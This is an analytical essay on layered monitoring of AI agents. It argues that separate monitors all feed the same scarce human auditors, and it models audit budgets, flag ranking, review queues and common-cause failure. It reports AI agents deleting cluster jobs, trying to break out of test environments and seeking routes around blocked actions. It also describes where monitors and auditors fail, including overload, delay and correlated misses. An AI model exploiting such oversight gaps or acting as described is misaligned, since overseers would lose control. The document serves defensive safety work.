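# Human Auditing Capacity as a Shared Bottleneck in Layered AI Monitoring

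## Why separate AI monitors end at the same human auditors

An AI agent is a language model that does a job on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending messages. It carries on from the results without a person choosing each step. The companies that develop these models also use them on a large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a company figure that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

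Nobody can watch that many agents by eye, so developers use other AI systems to do it. A monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's actions and flags any action, or whole transcript (the record of what the agent read, wrote and did), that may be harmful. An auditor is a person who examines flagged actions and decides whether they are harmful. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitoring system follows the agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a human. It also gives the usual reason for having several safeguards, or layers, which is that no single control catches everything and different controls catch different kinds of failure.

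How much safety the extra layers add depends on both the monitors and the far smaller number of people who receive their flags.

### One action, four layers

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a nightly backup that keeps failing. The agent finds that the backup script lacks permission to write to a storage folder, and its fix is a command that opens the folder to everyone in the company. This is a harmless shortcut if the folder holds test data, but a serious breach if it holds customer records. Anthropic has described its own monitoring layers in enough detail to trace the command through them.

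Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a command before the company's coding tool runs it. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and blocks them without asking anyone. The agent then usually tries a safer route or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the tool goes back to asking the user to approve actions. A doubtful case at this layer therefore goes to the engineer who set the task.

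If the classifier lets the command through, a transcript monitor may read the session later. Anthropic describes two such monitors in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The first reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The second also reads what the agent received, and it gets everything the first has flagged. Before an auditor sees flags from either monitor, an automated second-stage filter removes common kinds of false alarm, summarises what remains, and sends the most worrying transcripts to researchers in AI control, the field that studies how to keep a model's actions safe even if the model cannot be trusted.

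The agent may also have submitted its fix to the company's shared code. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a Claude model checks the proposed change for errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between its stated purpose and its real effect. A human engineer reviews the change before it goes in. Separately, the security team runs alarms designed to catch outside hackers and malicious employees. If the newly opened folder sets one off, someone on that team can trace the source.

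The doubtful case has now reached four groups of people: the user, the control researchers, a code reviewer and the security team. Not every layer, then, ends with the same people. The two transcript monitors overlap completely, because their flags go to the same researchers. The other layers overlap later. When strange behaviour turns up, by whatever route, Anthropic staff report it on the internal chat system and then decide how much effort an investigation deserves. OpenAI has a similar process. IT Brief UK reports that moderate-severity alerts from its monitoring of internal coding agents go to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. In a small firm that buys its agents rather than building them, the user, the code reviewer and the person on security duty could easily be the same engineer.

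### Why a person stands at the end

The most obvious reason is that monitors make mistakes, and often only someone who knows the work can correct them. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance breach, someone has to determine whether the agent made a defensible judgment call or a discriminatory one, which requires more than skill at sorting alerts.

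Stopping work also causes delays, so developers hesitate to let a machine do it on mere suspicion. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users cannot start a large task and walk away under the tool's cautious original setting, which asks them to approve every file change and shell command. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they expect more aggressive blocking to slow work too. Handing only the doubtful cases to a person seems like a good compromise, since most work proceeds and someone still checks what looks odd.

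Responsibility is another reason separate AI monitors end at human auditors. The European Union's AI Act requires that humans effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, as Srikumar and Nguyen note, and a classifier's score is unlikely to satisfy a regulator or a rejected client who wants an explanation. Inside a company, someone must also take responsibility for stopping a colleague's week-long training run.

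The human step may not be permanent. Pistillo and colleagues warn that long review times may push companies to let AI agents resolve flags themselves, for instance by killing jobs or withdrawing access. For now, most designs still fall back on a human auditor when a monitor is unsure.

### Monitors that block and monitors that only flag

A blocking monitor stops an action before it takes effect, so it protects the system even if no human is awake. A flag-only monitor just flags an action for a human to review, usually after it has happened, so all of its protective value depends on the auditor.

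A monitor's correct flag makes no difference if the case never reaches review. This happened twice at Anthropic, when Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The transcript monitor flagged the relevant exchange both times, but the rest of the pipeline never surfaced either case for review, probably because the second-stage filter emphasised graver dangers.

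Even when a flag reaches a person, the agent can keep running for hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run ended two and a half hours later. Such a delay may be tolerable if the agent's action can be undone, and catching the agent is still useful because it warns the developer about the next attempt. But the delay is far too long when the action is irreversible. Anthropic accepts this and calls after-the-fact monitoring an unsuitable safeguard against unrecoverable actions.

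Monitors don't block everything suspicious, partly because that would interrupt work and partly because a block usually stops only one action. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, the agent can still look for a way around it. One answer is to stop the whole task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this in test environments. If a model tries to break out, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who still has to work out what happened but no longer has to hurry to stop the agent.

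Real systems combine monitors that block actions with monitors that only flag them, and the mix determines how much the system depends on human auditors. Blocking suits a short list of clearly dangerous actions. Ambiguous actions, such as a command that could be a shortcut or a breach, tend to go to monitors that only flag, which pass them to people for review.

### Why most flags are false

A monitor typically gives each action a suspicion score and flags the action if its score is above a threshold. The monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and the term applies in the same way to an auditor or a whole system. A false positive is a flag on a harmless action, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. What the auditor sees also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful before any monitoring.

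Take 100,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Let the monitor have a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000. The auditors receive some 1,009 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general:

share of flags that are real = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

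Raising the monitor's catch rate barely changes this share. Even with a perfect catch rate, only 10 of 1,010 flags would be real. Most flags are false positives because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the share rises substantially only if the false-positive rate falls or the base rate rises. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but the monitor then catches fewer harmful actions. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70%, the auditors get 107 flags, of which 7 are real. They have far fewer false positives to read, but three harmful actions go unflagged.

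The choice between these settings depends on the audit budget, which is the number of flagged cases that auditors can examine properly in a given period. A team with a budget of 100 cases a week can read nearly all the cases flagged at the high threshold and about a tenth of those flagged at the low one.

The invented rates are close to published ones. In February Anthropic reported that its transcript monitor caught 91% of a set of synthetic attacks, and in April it reported that its current monitors flagged about 1% of monitored internal traffic. The base rate of harmful actions is harder to know because nobody can count the undetected ones.

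Automated monitors can flag far more transcripts than people can review. After several security incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and this coarse scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then scanned the flagged transcripts, and the results led back to four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. The coarse scan looked for things like web addresses, so nobody expected most of its flags to indicate harm. Still, one person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

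### The promise of 0.8%

Developers accept imperfect monitors because layering them seems to make up for their misses. Suppose that each of three layers misses 20% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of harmful actions get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), and a fourth such layer would cut that to 0.16%. Building a single monitor that good would be very hard. This approach is called defence in depth, and companies rely on it. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth and the monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

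The multiplication relies on the layers being independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the next neither more nor less likely. If the actions the first layer misses are also the ones the second is most likely to miss, the true figure is higher than 0.8%. In the extreme case, where all three miss exactly the same actions, it is 20%. There is already some reason to doubt that the automated layers are independent. In February, Anthropic ran both its transcript monitor and its automatic code reviewer on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and two copies of one model may well miss the same things.

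Auditors add a further source of doubt, which using different monitors does not remove. A flag-only layer succeeds only if the monitor raises the flag and the auditor then recognises the harm. A layer with a 20% miss rate could combine a monitor that catches 90% of harms with an auditor who recognises about 89% of the real flags. Developers have measured how well the monitors perform, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review the flags. If all three layers send their flags to the same auditor, they share a component and are not fully independent.

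The shared human auditors can cause the layers to fail in two ways. First, the monitors compete for the auditors' time, so every false positive from one monitor uses up minutes that a real flag from another may need. AI control researchers generally treat the audit budget as fixed and study how best to use it. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At the pace of human review that Anthropic has reported, clearing them would take nearly two years, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

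Monitors that report to the same auditors also share those auditors' errors. An auditor who is tired, mistaken about what harm looks like, or deceived by a model's plausible explanation will approve the same harmful action whichever monitor flagged it. Engineers call this a common cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several safeguards at once. Adding monitors doesn't help, because the existing ones may all have flagged the action correctly.

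Anthropic has disclosed a mistake of roughly this kind. Some of the environments in which it trains its models rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, and a human had to rule on each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many times this happened or whether haste was the cause. At the end of August it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

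## The arithmetic of one audit budget shared by several monitors

To see how much harm a team of auditors can miss for lack of time alone, we assume that they correctly judge every case they examine.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a week, where a run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Ten of these runs are harmful. Each monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the auditors can examine 600 cases a week. The numbers are invented, and the audit team is generously staffed by current standards. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

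### Three monitors can find less than one

With a single monitor, the auditors receive 8 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. They have time to examine 600 of these cases, or about 60%. If they choose cases at random, they examine about 4.8 of the harmful runs on average.

Now the company adds two more monitors with the same rates, and all three make their errors independently. Together they flag 99.2% of harmful runs, so 9.92 of the 10 reach the auditors' pile. But the chance that at least one monitor flags a given harmless run is now 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, which adds 2,970 false positives. The auditors can examine only a fifth of the 2,980 flagged cases, so they find about 2.0 harmful runs, less than half as many as with one monitor.

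When there are more flags than the auditors can handle and they choose at random, the result is just a product:

harmful runs examined = audit budget × share of flagged runs that are harmful

That share falls from 0.79% with one monitor to 0.33% with three. The extra monitors mostly flag harmful runs that the first already caught, but nearly all their false positives are new. Together, the extra monitors add 1.9 harmful runs and 1,970 harmless ones to the pile. The auditors would need a budget of about 1,430 cases to get back to 4.8.

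Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds something similar in a simulation of agents that ask a person to approve their actions. Past a certain point, sending the person more actions increases the number of dangerous ones that get through. Turan's result comes from assuming that the reviewer tires, but in this example the extra flags are harmful even though the auditors never tire.

### Reading the cases that monitors agree on first

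No sensible team would choose at random if it had something better to go on, and three monitors do provide something better. The auditors can see how many monitors flagged each run. If the monitors err independently, the week's runs divide up like this:

| Monitors that flag the run | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.12 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Two | 3.84 | 29.7 | 11% |
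| One | 0.96 | 2,940 | 0.03% |
| None | 0.08 | 97,020 | under 0.0001% |

Only about 39 runs have two or more flags, and they include 8.96 of the 10 harmful ones. Auditors who start with these and spend the rest of the week on randomly chosen single-flag cases examine about 9.1 harmful runs. With only one monitor, even unlimited auditors would find just eight, because that is all the monitor catches. The same monitors and staff can therefore find either 2.0 or 9.1 harmful runs, depending only on the order in which auditors read the cases.

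To get this gain, the company has to merge the flags into one list. If each monitor keeps its own queue and gets 200 of the 600 audits, the auditors find about 4.0 harmful runs. This is better than a random draw from the merged list, because a run with three flags has three chances to be picked, but it's still worse than having one monitor.

### When the monitors share their false positives

Agreement between monitors is good evidence of harm only if they rarely flag the same harmless runs. Suppose instead that all three monitors flag the same 1,000 harmless runs, perhaps because some routine job triggers all of them, but still catch harmful runs independently. The pile shrinks to about 1,010 cases, so reading at random now finds 5.9 harmful runs.

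Ranking by agreement does worse than that. The top of the list holds 1,000 harmless runs with three flags each, mixed with 5.12 harmful ones. The auditors have time to audit 60% of this group and find about 3.1 harmful runs. They never reach the runs with one or two flags, all of which are harmful. A team that knew this would audit the runs with the fewest flags first and find about 7.8 harmful runs.

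Real monitors probably fall between these extremes, where the value of ranking by agreement depends on whether the shared false positives fit inside the audit budget. If the three monitors share half of their false positives, about 500 harmless runs get three flags. The auditors can read all of those and still reach the two-flag cases, so ranking by agreement finds 9.0 harmful runs. If the monitors share 600 false positives, the three-flag cases use up the whole budget and ranking by agreement finds only 5.1. For a smaller team, far fewer shared false positives are enough to fill the budget. With a budget of 50 cases, 100 shared false positives cut the number of harmful runs examined from about 9 to 2.4.

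Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that screen requests to a language model, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Two independent monitors would together flag 1.99% of harmless requests, and two identical ones would flag 1%. The actual pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%, so a monitor shared between a tenth and a half of its false positives with its partner, whereas independent monitors would share one in a hundred. Karne measured pairs of monitors on single requests, so the figures may not apply to three monitors on agent runs, but an overlap of a tenth is enough to produce the 100 shared false positives that defeat the smaller team.

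A test on computer security logs was more encouraging. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five language models search the logs for signs of an attack. There were 350 distinct false positives that only one or two models made, and 19 that four or more made. The models are now more than a year old, but newer ones may well make such shared errors for the same reasons. In 18 cases the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Scheduled tasks run repeatedly, so a harmless one with a suspicious name could trigger an apparently unanimous alarm for the auditors every week. Giving the models different views of the same events may help. When they read both raw logs and a condensed version, only one of 75 false positives appeared in both.

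Research on AI judges, which are language models that grade or label text, is less encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

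The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. At the same correlation, three monitors would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5, and that changing the model family or prompt style does not remove the shared errors. These correlations combine misses with false positives, so they can't be used directly in the 100,000-run example, but they are a good reason not to assume independence.

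A company can estimate how many false positives two of its monitors share without knowing which runs are harmful. Nearly all flags on ordinary traffic are false positives, so the number of runs that both monitors flag is a good estimate.

### Where the next audit hour should go

Auditors want to know how likely a run is to be harmful, and the number of flags is only a rough guide. If the monitors are independent, auditors can calculate this probability. The odds that a run is harmful start at 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. Each flag multiplies the odds by the monitor's catch rate divided by its false-positive rate, which is 80 here. Each monitor that doesn't flag the run multiplies them by 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2. Two flags and one non-flag bring the odds to about 0.13, which corresponds to the 11% probability in the table.

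The calculation also shows why a flag deserves little weight if it comes from a monitor that often flags harmless cases. On one task in the security-log test, two of the models flagged 115 and 116 of the same 145 harmless stretches of log, so both must have flagged at least 86 of them. If a monitor flags 80% of harmless cases, its flag can multiply the odds that a case is harmful by at most 1.25, however confident its explanation sounds.

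Likelihood isn't everything either, because cases differ in how much damage they could do and how long they take to examine. For each case, auditors would like to know:

value per audit hour = probability of harm × harm that an audit would prevent ÷ hours needed

They should then work down the list from the highest value. The argument for this is a simple swap. If the auditors spend an hour on one case while a case with a higher value per hour sits unread, moving the hour to the unread case increases the harm they expect to find. The best plan is one where no such swap remains. (Cases can't always be cut into hours, so the last one or two may not fit neatly, but this hardly matters with hundreds of cases.)

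Suppose one flag has a 10% chance of revealing a serious breach and takes an hour to examine, while another has a 2% chance of revealing an equally serious breach and takes five minutes. In an hour, an auditor can examine twelve flags like the second and find 0.24 breaches on average, compared with 0.1 from examining the first, so the less suspicious flag should be examined first.

The monitor that raised a flag matters only because it affects how likely the flagged case is to be a real problem. Giving each monitor a fixed quota of audits therefore wastes time whenever the last case audited under one quota is less worth auditing than the first case left unread under another.

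Computer security researchers reached much the same rule earlier. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assigns each type of alert the effort needed to investigate it and caps the total effort a team can spend. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes the goal as ranking alerts to cover the most expected threat within the analysts' available time. But most of the studies it covers report how accurately a system classifies alerts, which doesn't show how much harm the analysts would find before running out of time.

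The rule is hard to follow in practice because nobody knows the probabilities exactly, and auditors who read only the top-ranked cases never learn whether the others are ranked correctly. It seems worth auditing a few randomly chosen low-ranked cases to check.

### Setting thresholds from the audit budget

So far each monitor's false-positive rate has been fixed at 1%, but a company can change it by moving the threshold. A natural approach is to start with how much the auditors can review and calculate how much each monitor catches within that limit.

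*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) evaluates monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts that covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor gives each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers then choose the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, and report the share of harmful transcripts the monitor catches at that threshold.

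They fix the false-positive rate rather than the share of flags that are real, because that share depends on the base rate of harmful traffic, which is far higher in a benchmark than in ordinary use. The false-positive rate depends only on harmless traffic, which every company has plenty of.

The choice of measure exposed a serious failure in a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. The monitor caught 96% of decomposition attacks within the 10% limit, but no threshold kept it within that limit on prompt injection. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of harmless transcripts. Another monitor's lowest rate was 86%.

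Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the "saturation floor". Suppose a monitor gives the top score to 63% of harmless transcripts. No threshold can separate these from harmful transcripts with the same score, so any threshold that flags something flags at least 63% of harmless transcripts. If the floor is higher than the false-positive rate the auditors can handle, the company must either leave the monitor off or overload them.

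The harmless transcripts in the injection test contained a malicious instruction that the agent had refused. A monitor that rates the conversation is therefore given much the same alarming text whether or not the agent obeyed. When the researchers gave the same model the same conversation but asked it to rate the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of injection attacks within the limit. So a high floor can result from how the monitor is prompted, and may be easy to fix. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools in this benchmark, so the exact rates may differ with real agents.

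A 10% limit is also far too loose for most teams. In the 100,000-run example, it would produce about 10,000 false positives a week. The auditors can review only 600 cases a week, which limits the false-positive rate to about 0.6% for all monitors combined, or 0.2% each for three independent monitors. A monitor whose false-positive rate can't go below 1% would pass a test at the 10% limit but still be unusable here.

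Holding several monitors to one combined limit also makes it less likely that adding another will help. Karne tested this on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was softer. With 1% of harmless requests flagged in total, the best single monitor missed 153 of the harmful ones. The best pair, flagging a request if either monitor did, missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Each added monitor required stricter thresholds for the others, and the harmful requests they no longer caught outnumbered the extra ones the new monitor caught. Averaging two monitors' suspicion rankings worked better than the best single monitor for one pair out of 21, which missed 133.

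When Karne let every monitor keep its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed only 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless ones. The best single monitor, loosened to the same 1.8%, missed 116. Nearly all the apparent benefit of the second monitor therefore came from flagging more requests, which someone has to read.

### How long a flag waits

Even a case that auditors do reach may reach them too late. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and wait for scarce attention. If examination times follow an exponential distribution (mostly short, with a few long ones) and the whole team works through one queue in order of arrival, their formula gives:

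average time in system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

A flag's delay is the time from when a monitor raises it until an auditor finishes with it. Suppose the auditors work around the clock and can clear 600 flags a week. If 540 arrive, the average delay is 1/60 of a week, or 2.8 hours. If 10% more arrive, or 594, the average delay is ten times as long, at 1/6 of a week, or 28 hours.

This happens because flags arrive in bunches. A team with plenty of slack clears a bunch quickly and is ready for the next one. At 300 flags a week, the average time would be 34 minutes. A team working at 99% of its capacity has almost no free time to catch up, so one bad day can delay cases long afterwards.

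In the more general formula, the wait before an audit begins grows with the variance of examination times. If most flags take a few minutes to examine but some take many hours, the wait could easily be five times as long as the simple formula gives, or nearly six days at 594 flags a week.

At 600 or more flags a week, the queue never reaches a stable length. If 700 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits about 12 days. The single monitor described at the start already produces 1,008 flags a week, so this team must either discard flags or fall further behind every week. If it keeps every flag and works in order of arrival, it still examines 4.8 harmful runs a week, but those runs are older each week.

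Joint ranking also helps here. If the auditors drop other work for the 39 or so cases that two or more independent monitors flag, the formula gives an average of 18 minutes for those cases, even while the rest of the queue grows without limit.

Some decisions can't wait even that long. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes a purchasing agent that needs a person's approval for orders of €50,000 or more. The system holds each order for ten minutes and refuses it if nobody answers. With 540 flags a week in the queue above, auditors would finish only about 6% of cases within ten minutes, so the system would refuse most of these orders before anyone had looked at them. If it let orders through by default instead, the approval step would provide almost no protection. Besanson concludes that companies have to set the flagging rule and the number of reviewers together, since a more sensitive rule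 can lengthen the wait until review comes too late to be useful.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that overloaded reviewers have a rational reason to check less. When the queue is longer, an extra hour on one case delays more of the others. The reviewer in their model therefore lets more low-risk work through unread and spends less time on the rest, even without being tired or careless.

### When flags grow faster than the team

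A company might escape all this by hiring. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks how long that can work in institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit more material. Naito's starting point is that reviewers can do their job properly only if

volume × time per item ≤ capacity

In the queue above, 540 flags at 0.28 hours each require about 151 hours of work, and the team has 168. The inequality holds, but with a margin of only about 17 hours.

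Naito then proves that if the workload grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. The proof compares logarithms. The logarithm of the workload rises in a straight line, while the logarithm of capacity rises more and more slowly. Since capacity starts out ahead, the two must cross exactly once. If capacity doesn't grow at all, the time until then is

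years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ workload) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

If a team receives 540 flags a week, can audit 600, and sees flag volume grow 30% a year, it will be overloaded in under five months. Hiring steadily, so that weekly capacity rises by 60 flags each year, delays the overload to about seven and a half months.

If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling audit capacity delays a shortage by only 2.6 years, the time the workload takes to double. Permanently removing 95% of the workload delays it by 11.4 years. If the workload doubled every year, as it might at a company that is rapidly deploying agents, doubling capacity would delay the shortage by just one year.

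Slowing growth does more, since with fixed capacity, cutting annual growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left. Hiring can also keep up if the team grows by the same percentage as its workload every year, but that gets harder as the team gets larger. Naito's own proposal is to cap the workload admitted to review. A cap protects the reviewers' time, but if demand keeps growing at 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, the share of demand admitted to review must fall by about 23% a year to keep the backlog from growing forever.

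In AI monitoring, better monitors can also slow the growth of the auditors' workload, because that workload depends on the number of flags rather than the number of runs. If the number of runs grows by 30% a year, a false-positive rate that falls by 23% a year keeps the number of flags about level. A single improvement, however large, only delays the problem. Longer agent runs may also take more time to audit, which would add to the workload.

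These dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Naito describes the inequality as an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and nobody has measured how fast the time per item is growing. Review probably also gets worse gradually as a team approaches its limit, rather than failing on the day the lines cross.

The argument also assumes open submission, meaning that anyone can send in work and the reviewing institution can't control how much arrives. This is roughly true of a patent office, but not of a company running its own agents. Naito excludes a similar case, AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its caseload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum review load for each reviewer and respond when it is exceeded, for instance by slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. A company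 can do this if it is willing to give up some of the agents' work. It has less control if it also monitors agents that its customers run, since the customers decide how many to start.

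## How one shared auditor changes the combined failure rate

Real auditors also misjudge some of the cases they examine. If the monitors can only flag actions, the system catches a harmful action only when a monitor flags it, an auditor examines the flag, and the auditor recognises the harm. The probability (P) of all this happening is

P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(examined, given flagged) × P(recognised, given examined)

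P(flagged) is the share of harmful actions that at least one monitor flags. A company can raise it by adding monitors or lowering their thresholds.

The probability that an auditor examines a flagged case depends on the audit budget and the order in which auditors read the cases. In the 600-case example with three independent monitors, a better reading order raised this probability from about 20% to 92%.

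P(recognised, given examined) is the auditor's catch rate. It depends on the auditor's skill, the time spent on the case and the evidence on the screen.

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. Since no factor can exceed 1, the product can't exceed the smallest factor.

A shortage of auditors' time can reduce either examination or recognition because, as Naito points out, reviewers with more work than time must either leave some of it unread or read all of it less thoroughly. A company that reports examining every flag may be reading them less thoroughly without noticing. Its count of caught cases may not reveal the problem, because the count leaves out the cases reviewers miss. If ten actions a week are harmful and the system catches 70% of them, the company counts seven. If the number of harmful actions doubles while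 the catch rate halves, the company still counts seven but misses 13 a week instead of three.

### The auditor's ceiling

Suppose the auditors have time to examine every flag and recognise 70% of the harmful actions they see. This figure is invented, though researchers have measured how often people catch rare dangers. The same three independent monitors as before, each flagging 80% of harmful actions, together flag 99.2%, so the whole system catches 0.992 × 0.7, or 69.4%.

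A fourth monitor would raise the flagged share to 99.84%, but it would raise the system's catch rate by less than half a point, to 69.9%. Improving the auditors' recognition rate from 70% to 80% instead would bring the catch rate to 79.4%, a gain of about ten points. Without better auditing, the catch rate can't exceed 70%, however many monitors the company adds.

The picture looks much better to anyone who treats each layer as a monitor with its own independent auditor. Each such layer would catch 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of harmful actions and miss 44%. Three of them would all miss only 0.44³, or 8.5%. With one shared auditor, the true figure is 30.6%, and the error grows with every monitor:

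| Monitors | Harm missed, separate auditors | Harm missed, one shared auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.0% |

The case for defence in depth usually relies on something like the middle column. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, suggests the layers should be independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safety techniques are no better than one if they always fail together. Monitors that share an auditor are somewhere between fully independent and always failing together.

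The company can raise the ceiling on detection by sending some flags to people who judge separately. Suppose two of the three monitors report to one team and the third reports to another, and each team recognises 70% of the harmful actions flagged to it, with independent errors. The first team then misses 32.8% of all harmful actions and the second misses 44%, so both miss only 14.4%. That is less than half the miss rate when one team reviews every flag from the same monitors. The drawback is that two people examine some of the same actions.

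Tests of monitors can hide the limit that human auditors impose by counting every referral to a human as a catch. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Each could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. One model referred 47 of the actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. If auditors caught 70% of the referred actions, it would have missed about 3.9%. Counting referrals as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the model that referred the most.

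### Common cause failure

Nuclear engineers have long had to allow for common cause failures, such as a maintenance mistake that disables all of a plant's backup pumps. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to do so. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β, strikes every redundant component at once, while the rest are independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, writes this in its risk handbook as

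Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where Q is the probability that a component fails. The term (1 − β)Q covers its independent failures and βQ the shared ones. If a system has n such components and needs only one of them to work, it fails with a probability of roughly

((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

If three pumps each fail to start 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three (β = 10%), they fail together about once in a thousand attempts. Nearly all of those joint failures come from the shared cause. Its rate, βQ, is 10% of 1% however many pumps there are, so a fourth pump would hardly help.

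In the monitoring example, each layer misses 44% of harmful actions, and the shared auditor accounts for 30 of those 44 points. That makes β about 68%. The formula then gives 0.14³ + 0.30, or 30.3%, close to the exact 30.6%. (The small gap arises because the formula is an approximation for rare failures.)

Using different components doesn't solve this if they still share a part. The NRC cites a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing that seals a pump failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. A plant has both types so that a problem with one won't stop the other, but both relied on the packing. Monitors that run on different models but report to the same auditor are in much the same position.

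The NRC advises its analysts against modelling such shared parts explicitly, because the data are too sparse, and tells them to treat the possible underestimate as an uncertainty. That seems reasonable for pump packing, which rarely fails, but it would be a bad way to treat an auditor who causes most of the misses.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that either one component fails or all of them do. Most US plant operators now use models in which some components can fail together, and the NRC calculates the share of each kind of failure from past events. But the NRC still considers the beta factor useful where information on common cause failures is limited, as it is for human audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI auditors and argues that a shared foundation model makes the problem worse than in traditional engineering,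 because the auditors share a component from the start.

### Why separately built checkers miss the same cases

The calculations above still assume that the monitors miss harmful actions independently of one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even checkers built by separate teams are unlikely to fail independently. They studied critical software, such as flight control, for which several programmers independently write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on each output.

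Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on a given input. Two versions picked at random then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If every input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty is zero and multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the correct combined failure rate. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than that calculation suggests, even though nobody copied anyone else's mistakes.

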